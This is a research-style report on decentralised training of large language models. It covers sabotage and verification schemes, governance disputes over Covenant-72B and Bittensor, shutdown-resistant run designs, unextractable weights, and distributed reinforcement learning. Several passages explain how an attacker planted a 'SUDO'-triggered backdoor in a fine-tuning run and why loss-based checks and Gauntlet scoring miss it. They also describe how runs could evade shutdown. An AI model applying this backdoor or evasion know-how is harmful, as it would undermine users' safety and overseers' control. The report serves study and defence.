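In *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) measured the damage by fine-tuning existing models with one corrupt stage. In one attack, the stage reversed the sign of every activation it sent. Attacking in 70% of steps raised the perplexity of a 350-million-parameter model from 41 to about 3,580 on one dataset. Attacking in 30% of steps gave a perplexity of 38, slightly better than with no attack. Lu and colleagues suspect that their models were overfitting, so the results at 30% are weak evidence of how much occasional sabotage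 a normal run could survive.

Their defence gives each machine a copy of its predecessor's layers, so that it can repeat the predecessor's calculation. This restored the models to normal, but it needs a trusted central server to narrow down which machine sent a false result. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the defence also uses about half of the network's computing power for checking.

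Dolatabadi and colleagues at Pluralis propose a method that needs less computation. They put trusted "verifiers", which can run on ordinary processors, between the stages. Each verifier keeps a moving average of the activations and gradients that pass through it, measures each new message's distance from that average, and compares this distance with those of earlier honest messages. If the median distance is 10 and the middle half of distances run from 9 to 11, the standard rule flags any distance more than 1.5 × 2 = 3 from the median, so below 7 or above 13. The verifier adjusts the 1.5 during training to keep false alarms rare. It bans a machine after five violations, or immediately if the deviation is enormous, and it removes one violation from the machine's count after 100 steps without a new one.

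The team trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on as many as 176 machines, and the method generally caught the most damaging attacks. Weaker attacks sometimes got through, but the team argues that these barely affect training. The method assumes that the verifiers and all machines in the first and last stages are honest, that more than half the machines in every other stage are honest, and that nobody cheats during an initial period of training.

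An attack can be dangerous without disrupting training. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model by controlling one of its four stages while others fine-tuned the model on financial conversations. The attacker first took the public base model and trained only their own stage, so that the model would answer harmful requests ending with the word "SUDO". They then subtracted the original parameters from the new ones to find the change that created the backdoor. During the real run, the attacker added a tenth of that change to their stage every 25 steps, ten times in all.

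The loss on the finance task barely changed, but with the trigger, the share of harmful prompts that got a safe response fell from 80% to 6%. After further safety training, the backdoor still worked on more than 60% of harmful prompts. When the attacker instead added the whole change at the start, the safety training erased it.

The attacker had to know the base model and which layers they would hold. The method also starts from a finished model, so it would be much harder to use in pre-training, where the parameters start out random. The attacker was also the only one holding that stage. In a system like Agora, averaging with other copies of the stage would dilute each addition, although the attacker could try making larger additions. Even so, watching the loss is not enough to protect a fine-tuning run that strangers can join.

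### How Gauntlet scores participants

Covenant AI used a system called Gauntlet to decide whose updates went into Covenant-72B. Lidin and colleagues first used it in 2025 to train a 1.2-billion-parameter model in a run that anyone could join. Gauntlet relies on validators, participants who score the others' work. Validators check whether an update improves the model, not whether the participant did the prescribed calculation, so participants are free to use faster software or more data.

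The main test measures how much an update Δ lowers the loss L on a random sample of text D:

score = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D),

where θ is the current model and β is a small step size. If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.498, the score is 0.002. An update that makes the model worse gets a negative score.

A copied update would pass this test, so Gauntlet also assigns each participant their own text every round. The validator calculates the score once on the assigned text and once on random text, then updates a running average:

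μ ← γμ + (1 − γ) × sign(score on assigned text − score on random text).

Someone who trained on their assigned text should usually do better on it, which pushes μ towards 1. A copied update has no special connection to the copier's assigned text, so the sign is positive about as often as negative and μ stays near zero.

Scores vary a lot between rounds, and a validator has time to test only a few participants in each, so Gauntlet uses only how those participants ranked. OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games, turns the rankings into a lasting rating for every participant. The validator also runs quick checks on a larger group. It checks whether each update arrived on time and in the right format, and it compares a few parameters with its own copy of the model to see whether the participant has fallen behind. Each failed check cuts the participant's μ by a quarter.

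The final score is μ multiplied by the rating, so someone who copies an update earns little, however good the update is. Payment grows with the square of a score's distance above the lowest score, so someone twice as far above it earns four times as much. People therefore earn more by pooling their hardware under one name than by splitting it among several.

Only the updates of the best-ranked participants go into the average, with 15 participants per round in the 2025 run and up to 20 in Covenant-72B. For Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues also scaled each update relative to the median norm (the norm is an update's overall size). If most updates have a norm of about 1 and somebody sends one with a norm of 1,000, scaling stops it from dominating the average. Scaling does not correct an update of normal size that points in the wrong direction.

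In simulations for the 2025 paper, ratings rose quickly for a participant who processed twice as much text and fell quickly for one who was three rounds behind. During the Covenant-72B run, an average of 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and the run used updates from 16.9 of them. Covenant AI deliberately kept a few spare participants, so the difference does not measure how many were cheating.

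### What Gauntlet can miss

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a participant could do harm that the scores do not detect, or send one very bad update before their rating falls. In the 2025 run, the validators tested five participants per round but averaged 15 updates, so at least ten were included each time based only on past results and the quick checks. Someone could therefore behave well for weeks and then attack. Limiting the size of each update reduces the harm from one bad round, but does less against a patient saboteur.

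The loss test is a poor way to find a backdoor because it uses ordinary text, on which a good backdoor has almost no effect. Participants in Covenant-72B also held the entire model, which gives an attacker access to more of it than the single stage in Ersoy and colleagues' experiment. But the attacker's changes would have to survive averaging with up to 19 other updates in every round, so one person alone might well fail.

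### Who controls existing runs

Most of these defences need a person or company to do the checking, which gives the checker some control over the run. In the 2025 version of Gauntlet, several validators influenced how much participants earned, but only the validator with the largest stake (tokens deposited as security) chose which updates to use and supplied newcomers with the official copy of the model. Lidin and colleagues say that later versions could share these jobs among validators too.

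Participants in Covenant-72B exchanged their updates through storage accounts at Cloudflare, an American internet company. Cloudflare could have halted the run by closing the accounts, at least until everyone had moved to another provider. Covenant AI's staff also changed training settings during the run. When fewer people took part than expected, the staff held the learning rate steady for 13,500 steps, and they later reduced the size of the outer step because progress had stalled. Participants had good reason to adopt such changes, since a copy of the model that differs from the validator's receives a lower score.

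Pluralis had even more control over Agora's public run. A single service, the Authorizer, decided who could join. It can check a machine's memory and connection, and whether its owner has altered the software. It then assigns the machine to a stage and issues a signed credential, which other machines can verify without contacting the Authorizer. The credentials soon expire, so Pluralis can expel someone by not renewing theirs. Pluralis's own machines also ran the first and last stages, so the company could have stopped training at once by switching them off.

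Avraham and colleagues call the run permissionless because anyone could apply, including strangers. It was not permissionless in the stricter sense that participants can join without an organiser's approval. They acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized".

Token networks add another form of control, because whoever sets the payments can attract participants or drive them away. Covenant-72B ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people in its own token, TAO, for work on AI projects called subnets. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) describes another Bittensor training project, in which validators continually measure each participant's work and pay in proportion. However, *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), an analysis of nearly two years of data from all active subnets, found that the size of a participant's stake strongly predicted their earnings, while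 the quality of their work had only a weak effect.

### The break between Covenant AI and Bittensor

On 9 April 2026, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Jacob Steeves, one of Bittensor's founders, of running the network alone while claiming that control was shared. The two had co-written the 2025 Gauntlet paper.

Formally, three people known as the "triumvirate" approved updates to the network through a shared account, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Covenant AI Announces Exit from Bittensor Project* (2026). Dare called this "decentralization theatre" and said that Steeves controlled the triumvirate and made changes whenever he liked. According to Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, Dare also said that Steeves had suspended token payments to Covenant AI's subnets, which cut off the team's income, and had sold large amounts of TAO to pressure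 the company.

Steeves denied this, saying that he had no special privileges and that his token sales were normal market activity, according to TodayOnChain's *Covenant AI Leaves Bittensor Amid Decentralization Concerns*. A report on index.vn noted that Bittensor's governance documents described the existing arrangement as transitional.

Covenant AI's own conduct also drew criticism. Yellow's *Bittensor's Most Powerful Builder Just Quit* reported that the company sold 37,000 TAO, worth about $10.2 million, after its announcement. TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* asked whether Dare was a whistleblower or had carried out a "rug pull", in which developers sell their tokens and abandon a project. The price of TAO fell from about $337 to $262.

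Both men had a lot of money at stake, and it is unclear from the news reports whether Steeves could act alone. But even without Dare's allegations, three people formally controlled changes to the network, so it was far from being a system that nobody controls.

The dispute is weaker evidence about whether anyone could have stopped the training, because Covenant AI had already finished the model. Cutting payments does not switch off anyone's computer, but if most people had joined a run for the money, they would probably leave fairly quickly.

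### Could a run have no off switch?

Kryś and colleagues distinguish two forms of central control. A run may depend on one server to combine the updates, or on an organisation that assigns work and monitors the machines. A true peer-to-peer run would need neither. Machines would join without approval and check one another's work using cryptographic proofs. If a machine failed, its replacement would get the parameters and instructions from other participants.

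Long's No-Off Problem would fully apply to such a run. To stop it, all the participants would have to give up their income and leave within a short time, and newcomers would have to turn down the chance to replace them.

Spare copies of each piece of a model protect a training run against volunteers going offline, but they also make the run harder for a government to shut down. Suppose a model is split into 60 pieces and a government switches off half the machines, chosen at random. With four copies of each piece, the chance that at least one copy of every piece survives is only 2%. With 20 copies, it is 99.99%.

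Developers hope to build training runs with no off switch, but none of the runs described so far was like this. An order to Pluralis would have stopped Agora's run. An order to Cloudflare, or to whoever ran the main validator, would at least have interrupted Covenant-72B.

Gatekeepers have lasted partly because they help protect runs from sabotage. Dolatabadi and colleagues' method needs trusted verifiers, Lu and colleagues' method needs a trusted server, and Agora's averaging runs on machines that Pluralis owns. A developer who removed these today would make the run harder to shut down but easier to sabotage, and a government could then use Long's emergency method of joining the run and feeding it bad updates. A network that could reliably catch cheats without trusting anyone in particular would be more worrying. Gorbunov and colleagues' system of mutual checks is a step towards that for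 models small enough to fit on every machine.

Gatekeepers also help a government only if it can identify them and has some power over them. Pluralis is a known company, but an anonymous validator in an uncooperative country would be much harder to reach. Stopping the training also doesn't remove copies of the model that already exist. Covenant AI published Covenant-72B's weights, including versions saved partway through training, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model or continue training it.

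### Models that no participant can copy

Pluralis's plan to pay contributors depends on preventing that kind of copying, and splitting the model into stages is not enough to prevent it. A thief could keep leaving and rejoining under new names until they had collected every stage. If the thief controls 1% of the machines and there are ten copies of each stage, they would receive any given stage about once in every ten reassignments.

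*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make stages collected at different times incompatible. Suppose one stage ends by multiplying its signal by 3 and the next begins by multiplying it by 5, so together they multiply it by 15. The two machines pick a random number, say 2. The first changes its 3 to 6, the second changes its 5 to 2.5, and both delete the 2. Next time they pick 4, which gives 24 and 0.625. The product is 15 after each change, but a thief who took the 6 earlier and the 0.625 later gets 3.75, and the stolen model doesn't work.

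The real method uses large random matrices instead of single numbers. The first machine multiplies its last weight matrix by a matrix T, and the second multiplies its first weight matrix by the inverse, T⁻¹, so the two cancel out. Long and colleagues applied 10,000 such changes to models of 0.5 and 1 billion parameters without noticeably affecting their quality. The method increased training time by 1.6%.

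A thief could still join mismatched stages and retrain the result. Long and colleagues found that this took at least 60% of the text needed to train the model from scratch. That is a strong deterrent for an expensive model, but it falls short of the goal in Long's 2024 paper that stealing a model should take more computing power than training a new one.

The protection also depends on how the network divides the model. Long and colleagues estimate the chance that a thief collects a matching set as roughly

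T × (3pR)^S,

where T is now the number of times the weights change, p is the thief's share of the machines, R is the number of copies of each stage and S is the number of stages. Take a network of 1,000 machines, ten of which belong to the thief. With 100 stages and ten copies of each, 3pR is 0.3 and the chance is negligible even after a million changes. With ten stages and 100 copies of each, 3pR is 3 and the estimate is far above one, which means the thief would almost certainly succeed. So the method needs many stages with few copies, whereas surviving dropouts needs plenty of copies.

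Contributors to Agora's public run could not have collected the whole model, because they could not join the first or last of its seven stages. Pluralis probably could have, because its machines ran those two stages and saved backups of the others. This is hard to reconcile with Avraham and colleagues' statement that no single party ever has all the weights.

If Pluralis achieves its aim, nobody will be able to leak the model or hand it to an inspector. A court can order a company to surrender or delete a model's weights, but no participant in this kind of network would have the full weights to surrender. Outside researchers could buy access and test the model's answers, but examining its parameters would require simultaneous help from at least one holder of every stage.

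However, shutting down such a model might be easier than withdrawing one with published weights. It would exist only inside the network, and it would stop working if all the machines holding any one stage went offline. An old backup of that stage would not fit the current versions of the others. The authorities would therefore need to find only the machines holding one stage, but the design deliberately hides which stage each machine holds.

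## Reinforcement learning across scattered machines

Slow links severely hamper pre-training because the machines have to keep combining their updates. Reinforcement learning, which developers use after pre-training to improve a model's reasoning, requires machines to do this much less often. Most of the work is running the model on tasks, which machines can do without contacting one another.

### The training loop

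One step of reinforcement learning goes like this:

1. Nodes use the current model to make several attempts at each task, such as a maths problem.
2. A program scores the attempts, for example by checking the final answer or running tests on code.
3. A smaller group of machines, the trainer, updates the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.
4. The trainer sends the new weights to the nodes.

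GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, compares a model's attempts at the same task. In its simplest version, an attempt's "advantage" is its score minus the group's average. If 4 of 16 attempts are right and score 1, and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all 16 succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

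The nodes never calculate gradients, so they have little to upload. At four bytes per token, an attempt of 10,000 tokens takes up 40 kilobytes, which a typical home connection can send in about 5 milliseconds. The nodes also need less memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, training a 32-billion-parameter model takes 512 gigabytes, but running it takes about 64 gigabytes, plus some working space.

Kryś and colleagues write that the ratio of forward to backward passes can easily reach 1,000 to 1. This ratio overstates the imbalance in work, because a model needs a separate forward pass for every token it generates, while one training pass covers thousands of tokens. Per token, training takes about three times as much arithmetic as generation. But Epoch AI points out that generation takes more chip time, because the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from their own memory.

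### Hiding the time it takes to send the weights

The new weights are the only large message between the trainer and the nodes. In a synchronous run, the nodes wait while the trainer updates the model and sends it out, and then the trainer waits for new attempts. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the nodes keep making attempts with an older version until the new one arrives, and the trainer trains the model on those attempts. According to Epoch AI, the attempts often come from a model two to five steps old.

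*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) gives timings from a run by Prime Intellect, the startup that trained INTELLECT-1. In one of the two main experiments, sending the weights to all the nodes took 14 minutes on average, and collecting enough checked attempts took another 22. Training on them then took about 22 minutes. If these stages ran one after another, they would take about 58 minutes, and the trainer would be idle for 36 of them. Using attempts from a model two steps old kept the trainer busy almost all the time.

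Old attempts do less harm than stale gradients did in Learning@home, because an old attempt is still either right or wrong and the trainer calculates a fresh gradient from it. When Jaghouar and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on attempts up to four steps old, its rewards rose about as fast as in a synchronous run. The model was small, though, and they say longer delays need more study.

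### INTELLECT-2

INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, a published 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba that had already been through reinforcement learning. Over two weeks in 2025, outside contributors' machines made the attempts, and a cluster that Prime Intellect trusted updated the model.

The tasks were 259,000 maths problems and 26,000 programming problems. A correct answer scored 1 and anything else 0. Programs that passed only some of their tests also got 0, so that the model would not learn to exploit the tests. The prompt also told the model how long to think, and the full reward was

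reward = task score − 0.0003 × |target length − actual length|,

so missing the target by 1,000 tokens cost 0.3. The runs ended before the model had learned to keep to the targets.

Each step used 16 attempts at each of 256 tasks, or 4,096 in all, and the trainer made eight updates before sending out new weights. If all the attempts at a task got the same score, the system discarded them and requested more from the nodes. The team had already removed tasks that were too easy or too hard. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, rewards barely rose until the team kept only problems the model solved in one to four of eight attempts.

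Discarding attempts wastes work, but scattered machines can do this kind of work. Jaghouar and colleagues report that the nodes used 4.5 times as much compute as the trainer, although elsewhere they put the ratio at about four. If these figures count arithmetic operations, the nodes must have generated at least 13 tokens for every one the trainer learned from. That seems high, so the figures may instead reflect the chips' capacity.

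### Checking strangers' attempts

A node could save computation by running a smaller or compressed model and passing off the text as the real model's. Prime Intellect guards against this with TOPLOC, which has the node record a compact fingerprint of the model's internal activations every 32 tokens as it generates text. This slows generation by about 1%. A trusted validator then runs the correct model over the finished text and compares the fingerprints, allowing for small rounding differences between chips.

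Validation is up to 100 times faster than generation. The node generating the text has to finish each token before it can start the next, but the validator already has the whole text and can process all the tokens at once. It can also check only a random sample of submissions, since node operators can't predict which ones it will pick.

A node could cheat by generating the text with a small model and then running the large one over it once to get a valid fingerprint. Such text contains too many tokens to which the large model gives a very low probability, so validators check for them. Nodes also can't choose easy tasks, because a formula based on their address and the step number assigns their tasks. Nor can they cut attempts short, because each attempt must reach the maximum length or end with a stop token to which the model gave a probability above 10%. A node that submits invalid work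 loses its place in the run.

This is much better protection than anyone has for pre-training, where Long found no practical way to prove that a participant had done the work on a frontier model. The scores seem less well protected, because nodes ran the programming tests themselves and the only check on reported scores is that they fall within set bounds. A saboteur might therefore follow the rules when generating answers but report wrong answers as right.

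### Did the training improve the model?

Jaghouar and colleagues compared INTELLECT-2 with its base model on five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

The gains are very small, which Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025) attributes to the extensive reinforcement learning QwQ-32B had already had.

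The gains may also be due to chance. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine small reasoning models repeatedly and found that scores on maths benchmarks could vary by 5 to 15 percentage points depending on the random seed. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points, more than INTELLECT-2's whole gain. Averaging several runs reduces the uncertainty, but if single runs typically vary by six points, an average of ten is still uncertain by about two.

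Kryś and colleagues go further and write that INTELLECT-2 "seems to underperform relative to its base model", citing a study by Hochlehnert and colleagues. That study's main results cover models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and do not include INTELLECT-2, so they are better evidence that small gains are unreliable than that INTELLECT-2 got worse.

Even if INTELLECT-2 is no better than QwQ-32B, training on scattered machines may not be the reason. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested models that had started from distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 (smaller models trained on its output) and found that reinforcement learning had not significantly improved most of them. Jaghouar and colleagues found QwQ-32B less stable to train than a similar model, and suspect that its earlier reinforcement learning was the cause. The length targets may also have made a difference.

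QwQ-32B had room to improve. *RLAX* (2025) describes a centralised system that used 1,024 of Google's TPU chips for just under 13 hours and raised the model's pass@8, the share of problems it solves at least once in eight attempts, by 12.8%. INTELLECT-2 used different methods and measures, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of spreading out the machines. Running INTELLECT-2's exact recipe in one data centre would be a much better test.

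Prime Intellect used the same kind of asynchronous training for its next model, INTELLECT-3, but Epoch AI reports that this run was centralised. The results were much stronger. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) reports that the model beat GLM-4.5 Air, which another company had built from the same base model, on every benchmark tested. This suggests that Prime Intellect's general approach works, but does not show that it works as well on strangers' machines. Epoch AI expects the approach to help future decentralised runs.

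### Sending only the weights that changed

INTELLECT-2's weights came to 62 gigabytes, and sending them in 14 minutes required about 590 megabits per second. At 100 megabits per second, the download would take 83 minutes, and the trainer would finish almost four more steps in that time.

*AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to shrink this message without losing any information. In the models examined, only about 1–3% of the weights sent to the nodes changed in each step. The trainer keeps 32-bit parameters but sends copies rounded to 16 bits, and reinforcement learning makes such small updates that most don't change the rounded values. Near 0.02, neighbouring 16-bit values are about 0.0001 apart, so an update of 0.000001 changes the rounded value only about once in a hundred times.

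AuroraRL therefore sends only the new values and their positions. It stores each position as the distance from the previous one, which usually fits in one byte. For an 8-billion-parameter model, this cut the message from about 16 gigabytes to 202 megabytes, a 79-fold reduction by the team's count. With the same reduction, INTELLECT-2's 83-minute download would take about a minute, or perhaps several, because more weights would change over eight updates.

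The system also handles churn well. Each node gets a time limit for every task, and if it disappears, the task goes back into the pool, so nobody has to repair a pipeline or restart a round of averaging.

Ruan and colleagues tested models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on data-centre chips in up to four regions. Training ran within 9% of the speed they calculated for a single data centre with very fast links. Renting 16 chips from two providers cost $26–27 an hour, compared with $32–38 for a tightly connected cluster, and the dispersed set-up processed 21–59% more tokens per dollar. By contrast, Rahman estimated that dispersing a pre-training run at the European threshold would roughly triple its cost. If the saving holds at larger scales, companies will have a commercial reason to disperse this stage of training.

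Some developers already spread reinforcement learning across several regions. Ruan and colleagues report that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, did this for Composer 2, a model with about a trillion parameters. It used three GPU regions and four CPU regions because no single region had enough capacity. One company directed the work, so the training was distributed rather than decentralised, but it was on a far larger scale than INTELLECT-2.

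### How much of the work could be dispersed

When Prime Intellect launched *INTELLECT-2*, it called reinforcement learning the first chance for decentralised training "to reach state-of-the-art performance". Jaghouar and colleagues expect generating attempts to take a growing share of the compute, because models fail more often on harder problems and need more attempts to produce a useful one. This is one reason Kryś and colleagues expect capable models to spread, since people can help generate attempts with weaker hardware and ordinary internet connections.

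How much this matters depends on how much of a model's training is reinforcement learning. If it makes up half the total compute and the nodes do four fifths of that half, 40% of the total could move to scattered machines. If reinforcement learning makes up only a tenth, the figure is 8%. The rest is pre-training and updates to the model, which are harder to disperse.

The method also depends on a strong base model. A model that fails every attempt gets no advantages to learn from, so reinforcement learning can't replace pre-training. But a group can avoid doing the pre-training itself by starting from published weights, as Prime Intellect did, or from a model that strangers pre-trained together, such as the one Lidin and colleagues describe.

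Many volunteers' machines have too little memory to take part, because every node must be able to run the whole model. At 16 bits per parameter, QwQ-32B takes up more than 60 gigabytes, about twice what the largest gaming cards hold. Kryś and colleagues note that an Apple computer with 512 gigabytes can run DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. That requires compressing the model to about six bits per parameter or fewer, and TOPLOC would reject text from a compressed copy unless the organisers had approved that version for everyone. Several machines could also share one copy, but they would have to exchange activations for every token.

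The model's updates are also still computed centrally. INTELLECT-2 relied on Prime Intellect's trainer and validators, on trusted servers that passed on the weights, and on a central program that invited nodes and assigned their work. An order to the company would have stopped the run. Jaghouar and colleagues suggested dispersing the trainer as well, either with DiLoCo or by merging separately trained models, but had not tried this. AuroraRL's compression would not help much, because trainers that share the work of updating the model have to exchange gradients, which lack the gaps created by rounding that the compression relies on.

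But a central trainer doesn't have to be large. Ruan and colleagues updated their 14-billion-parameter model on six H100s, too few for a government to spot from satellite images or power use.

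## What decentralised runs have achieved so far

Nobody has yet trained a large model on small machines in pre-training, the harder stage to decentralise. Of the best-documented decentralised runs, Covenant-72B produced a fairly large model but required each participant to supply a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips. Pluralis-8B, the public run on Agora, accepted people with a single graphics card but used only about a sixteenth as much compute.

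| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished | 2024 | Unfinished when tested | March 2026 | June 2026 |
| Parameters | 10 billion | 40 billion | 72.7 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Tokens | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 0.5 trillion |
| FLOP | 6 × 10²² | 2.9 × 10²³ | 4.8 × 10²³ | 3.1 × 10²² |
| Contributing at once | Up to 14 nodes | – | 17 on average, at most 20 | About 60 outside nodes |
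| Machine needed | 8 H100s | – | 8 B200s | One card with 24 GB |
| Total capacity in H100-equivalents | Up to 112 | – | About 300 | About 40 |
| Who could join | Approved participants | Approved participants | Anyone with the hardware | Anyone the Authorizer admitted |

The FLOP figures are 6ND estimates, except for Pluralis-8B, where Pluralis measured the total. The H100-equivalents compare the chips' advertised speeds, which no training run fully achieves.

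### INTELLECT-1 and Consilience

When Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-1, Clark (2024), in *Import AI 393*, called it the world's largest public distributed training run.

Lidin and colleagues report that INTELLECT-1's nodes trained for about 38 minutes between synchronisations and then exchanged updates for 8.3 minutes, so the chips were training 82% of the time. The model has only 10 billion parameters, so the 8-bit pseudo-gradients the nodes sent come to 10 gigabytes. If 14 nodes pass these around a ring, each has to send about 18.6 gigabytes. Doing so in 8.3 minutes takes an upload speed of about 300 megabits per second, five times that of a typical home connection.

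Consilience was the next step up in size. It ran on Psyche, Nous Research's network, and used DeMo, a method in which nodes exchange small messages after every step. Lidin and colleagues tested a checkpoint trained on 1.2 trillion tokens. It did worse than INTELLECT-1 on all seven of their tests, despite using nearly five times the compute. It scored 24% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, where guessing would get 25%.

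The model was tested before the run finished, and language models usually improve a good deal near the end of training, when developers reduce the size of the updates. The two models were also trained on different text. Consilience is therefore weak evidence against DeMo, but it showed that a bigger decentralised run doesn't necessarily produce a better model.

### Covenant-72B

Covenant AI's run combined SparseLoCo's compressed updates with Gauntlet's scoring of participants. Templar, the Bittensor subnet where the run took place, announced a target of at least 1.2 trillion tokens in *Checkpoint One*, but the run ended at about 1.1 trillion. At least 70 different participants contributed over the course of the run.

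Lidin and colleagues give enough detail to estimate the training time. In each round, about 17 participants each did 30 steps, with 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step. That is about 200 million tokens per round, so the run needed about 5,500 rounds. A round lasted just over 21 minutes, so training would have taken about 80 days without interruptions.

Steffen Cruz of Macrocosmos, a startup with a rival training network, puts the cost of renting eight B200s at about $50 an hour. At that rate, the machines whose updates went into the model would have cost about $1.6 million, and the spare participants would have added perhaps another $800,000. That is cheap for a model of this size, but taking part wasn't volunteering in the Folding@home sense. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz objects that the run was permissionless only as a protocol, because "almost no one can join". He has a commercial interest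 in making this criticism, but the hardware requirement supports it.

The participants were mostly anonymous and the method was designed for ordinary internet links, but the machines were data-centre hardware. A server with eight B200s can draw about 14 kilowatts, and hardly anybody keeps one at home. Some coverage suggested otherwise, such as BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), which described the participants as "a few dozen anonymous miners on home internet connections".

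### Pluralis-8B

Pluralis's public run started on 14 May 2026 and lasted 40 days. Avraham and colleagues count 330 contributor nodes belonging to 176 operators. Each node needed a graphics card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of system memory, a download speed of 200 megabits per second and a delay of at most 80 milliseconds.

This was a much harder test of churn than Covenant-72B. Nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times, counting each return separately. When a large group left at once around step 40,000, the loss rose but recovered within a few thousand steps. Pluralis allowed only about 60 outside nodes at a time. Computers at 612 internet addresses tried to join, and those at 404 of the addresses never got in.

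Avraham and colleagues describe the hardware as predominantly consumer GPUs. Over the whole run, 55% of the nodes used gaming cards, either the RTX 4090 or the RTX 5090. The rest used workstation cards or the L40S, a data-centre card. By late June, the gaming cards' share had fallen to about 40% of the nodes online, and the L40S had become the most common card.

The computers around those cards also looked more like rented servers and small professional set-ups than home PCs. The median node had 504 gigabytes of RAM, many times what a gaming PC has, and a download speed of 703 megabits per second. The run did include weaker machines.

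Pluralis also supplied much of the computing power. Its machines ran the first and last stages, which had 30% of the pool's capacity, and it supplied four of the roughly 16 machines in each of the five middle stages. Outsiders provided between 44% and 52% of the total, depending on how fast Pluralis's machines in the middle stages were.

The pool could in theory perform about 40,000 trillion operations per second, about the same as 40 H100s. Just over two of the participants in Covenant-72B would have matched that. At the speed of the Pluralis run, training Covenant-72B, which used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, would have taken about 21 months.

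#### What the 63% means

Avraham and colleagues report that Agora reached 63% of the efficiency of a centralised run, measured as tokens processed per trillion operations the chips could theoretically perform. Agora processed 4.2, compared with about 6.7 when Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, is trained on H100s in one cluster.

This figure is impressive for machines connected over the internet, and it includes time lost to waiting. Chips in the middle stages were busy only about 46% of the time. Some of the idle time was deliberate, because Pluralis admitted more machines to those stages than it needed so that departures would not slow the run.

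Faster cards did not reliably process more batches. The L40S processed more than the RTX PRO 6000, which is rated about 40% faster. Bandwidth above the minimum made no difference, but nodes with the longest delays processed about 40% fewer batches than those with the shortest. The nodes with short delays also tended to have L40S cards, so delay was probably not the only cause of this gap.

The 63% figure measures speed and does not account for any loss of quality. To assess quality, Pluralis compared the training loss with that of a centralised run that used the same compression and averaging. The centralised run's loss was slightly lower, but that run covered only the first 27,000 of 60,000 steps.

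Pluralis-8B also stopped early. Its learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was due to fall over 154,900 steps, or about 1.3 trillion tokens. At step 60,000 it should still have been at about 63% of its peak. The model would probably have improved if Pluralis had finished the schedule, so the run is better evidence that the system works than of how good a model it can produce.

### How good is Covenant-72B?

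Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with other decentralised models and with three models trained in data centres: K2, from the open research project LLM360, and two sizes of Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023. They gave every model the same tests, with no worked examples in the prompts. The compute figures below are 6ND estimates.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Llama-2-7B | Consilience | Covenant-72B | K2 (65B) | Llama-2-70B |
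|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 6 × 10²² | 8.4 × 10²² | 2.9 × 10²³ | 4.8 × 10²³ | 5.5 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 32.7 | 41.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 44.8 | 45.1 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag (finishing a passage) | 70.3 | 76.2 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 63.3 | 69.4 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
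| Average of all seven tests | 57.7 | 61.3 | 49.0 | 69.6 | 69.3 | 71.3 |

Covenant-72B beat Llama-2-70B on two of the seven tests and lost on five. Their average scores are close, and Covenant-72B used 57% as much compute. Taken at face value, these results would mean that training over the internet did not reduce the model's quality.

The comparison can't establish that, because the models were trained on different data. Nearly all of Covenant-72B's training text came from DCLM, a collection of carefully filtered web pages published in 2024, a year after Llama 2. The run ended with a short phase on better material, over a quarter of which was instructions and answers. Lidin and colleagues say that the comparisons are not fully controlled. They attribute their model's worse results on some tests to data and training recipes, which could also explain its better results on others.

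In 2024, DCLM's creators trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly from the DCLM collection. It scored 64% on MMLU when given five worked examples, while the chat version of Covenant-72B scored 67.4% in the same format. The smaller model used less than a quarter of the compute, so good data may explain much of Covenant-72B's success on that test.

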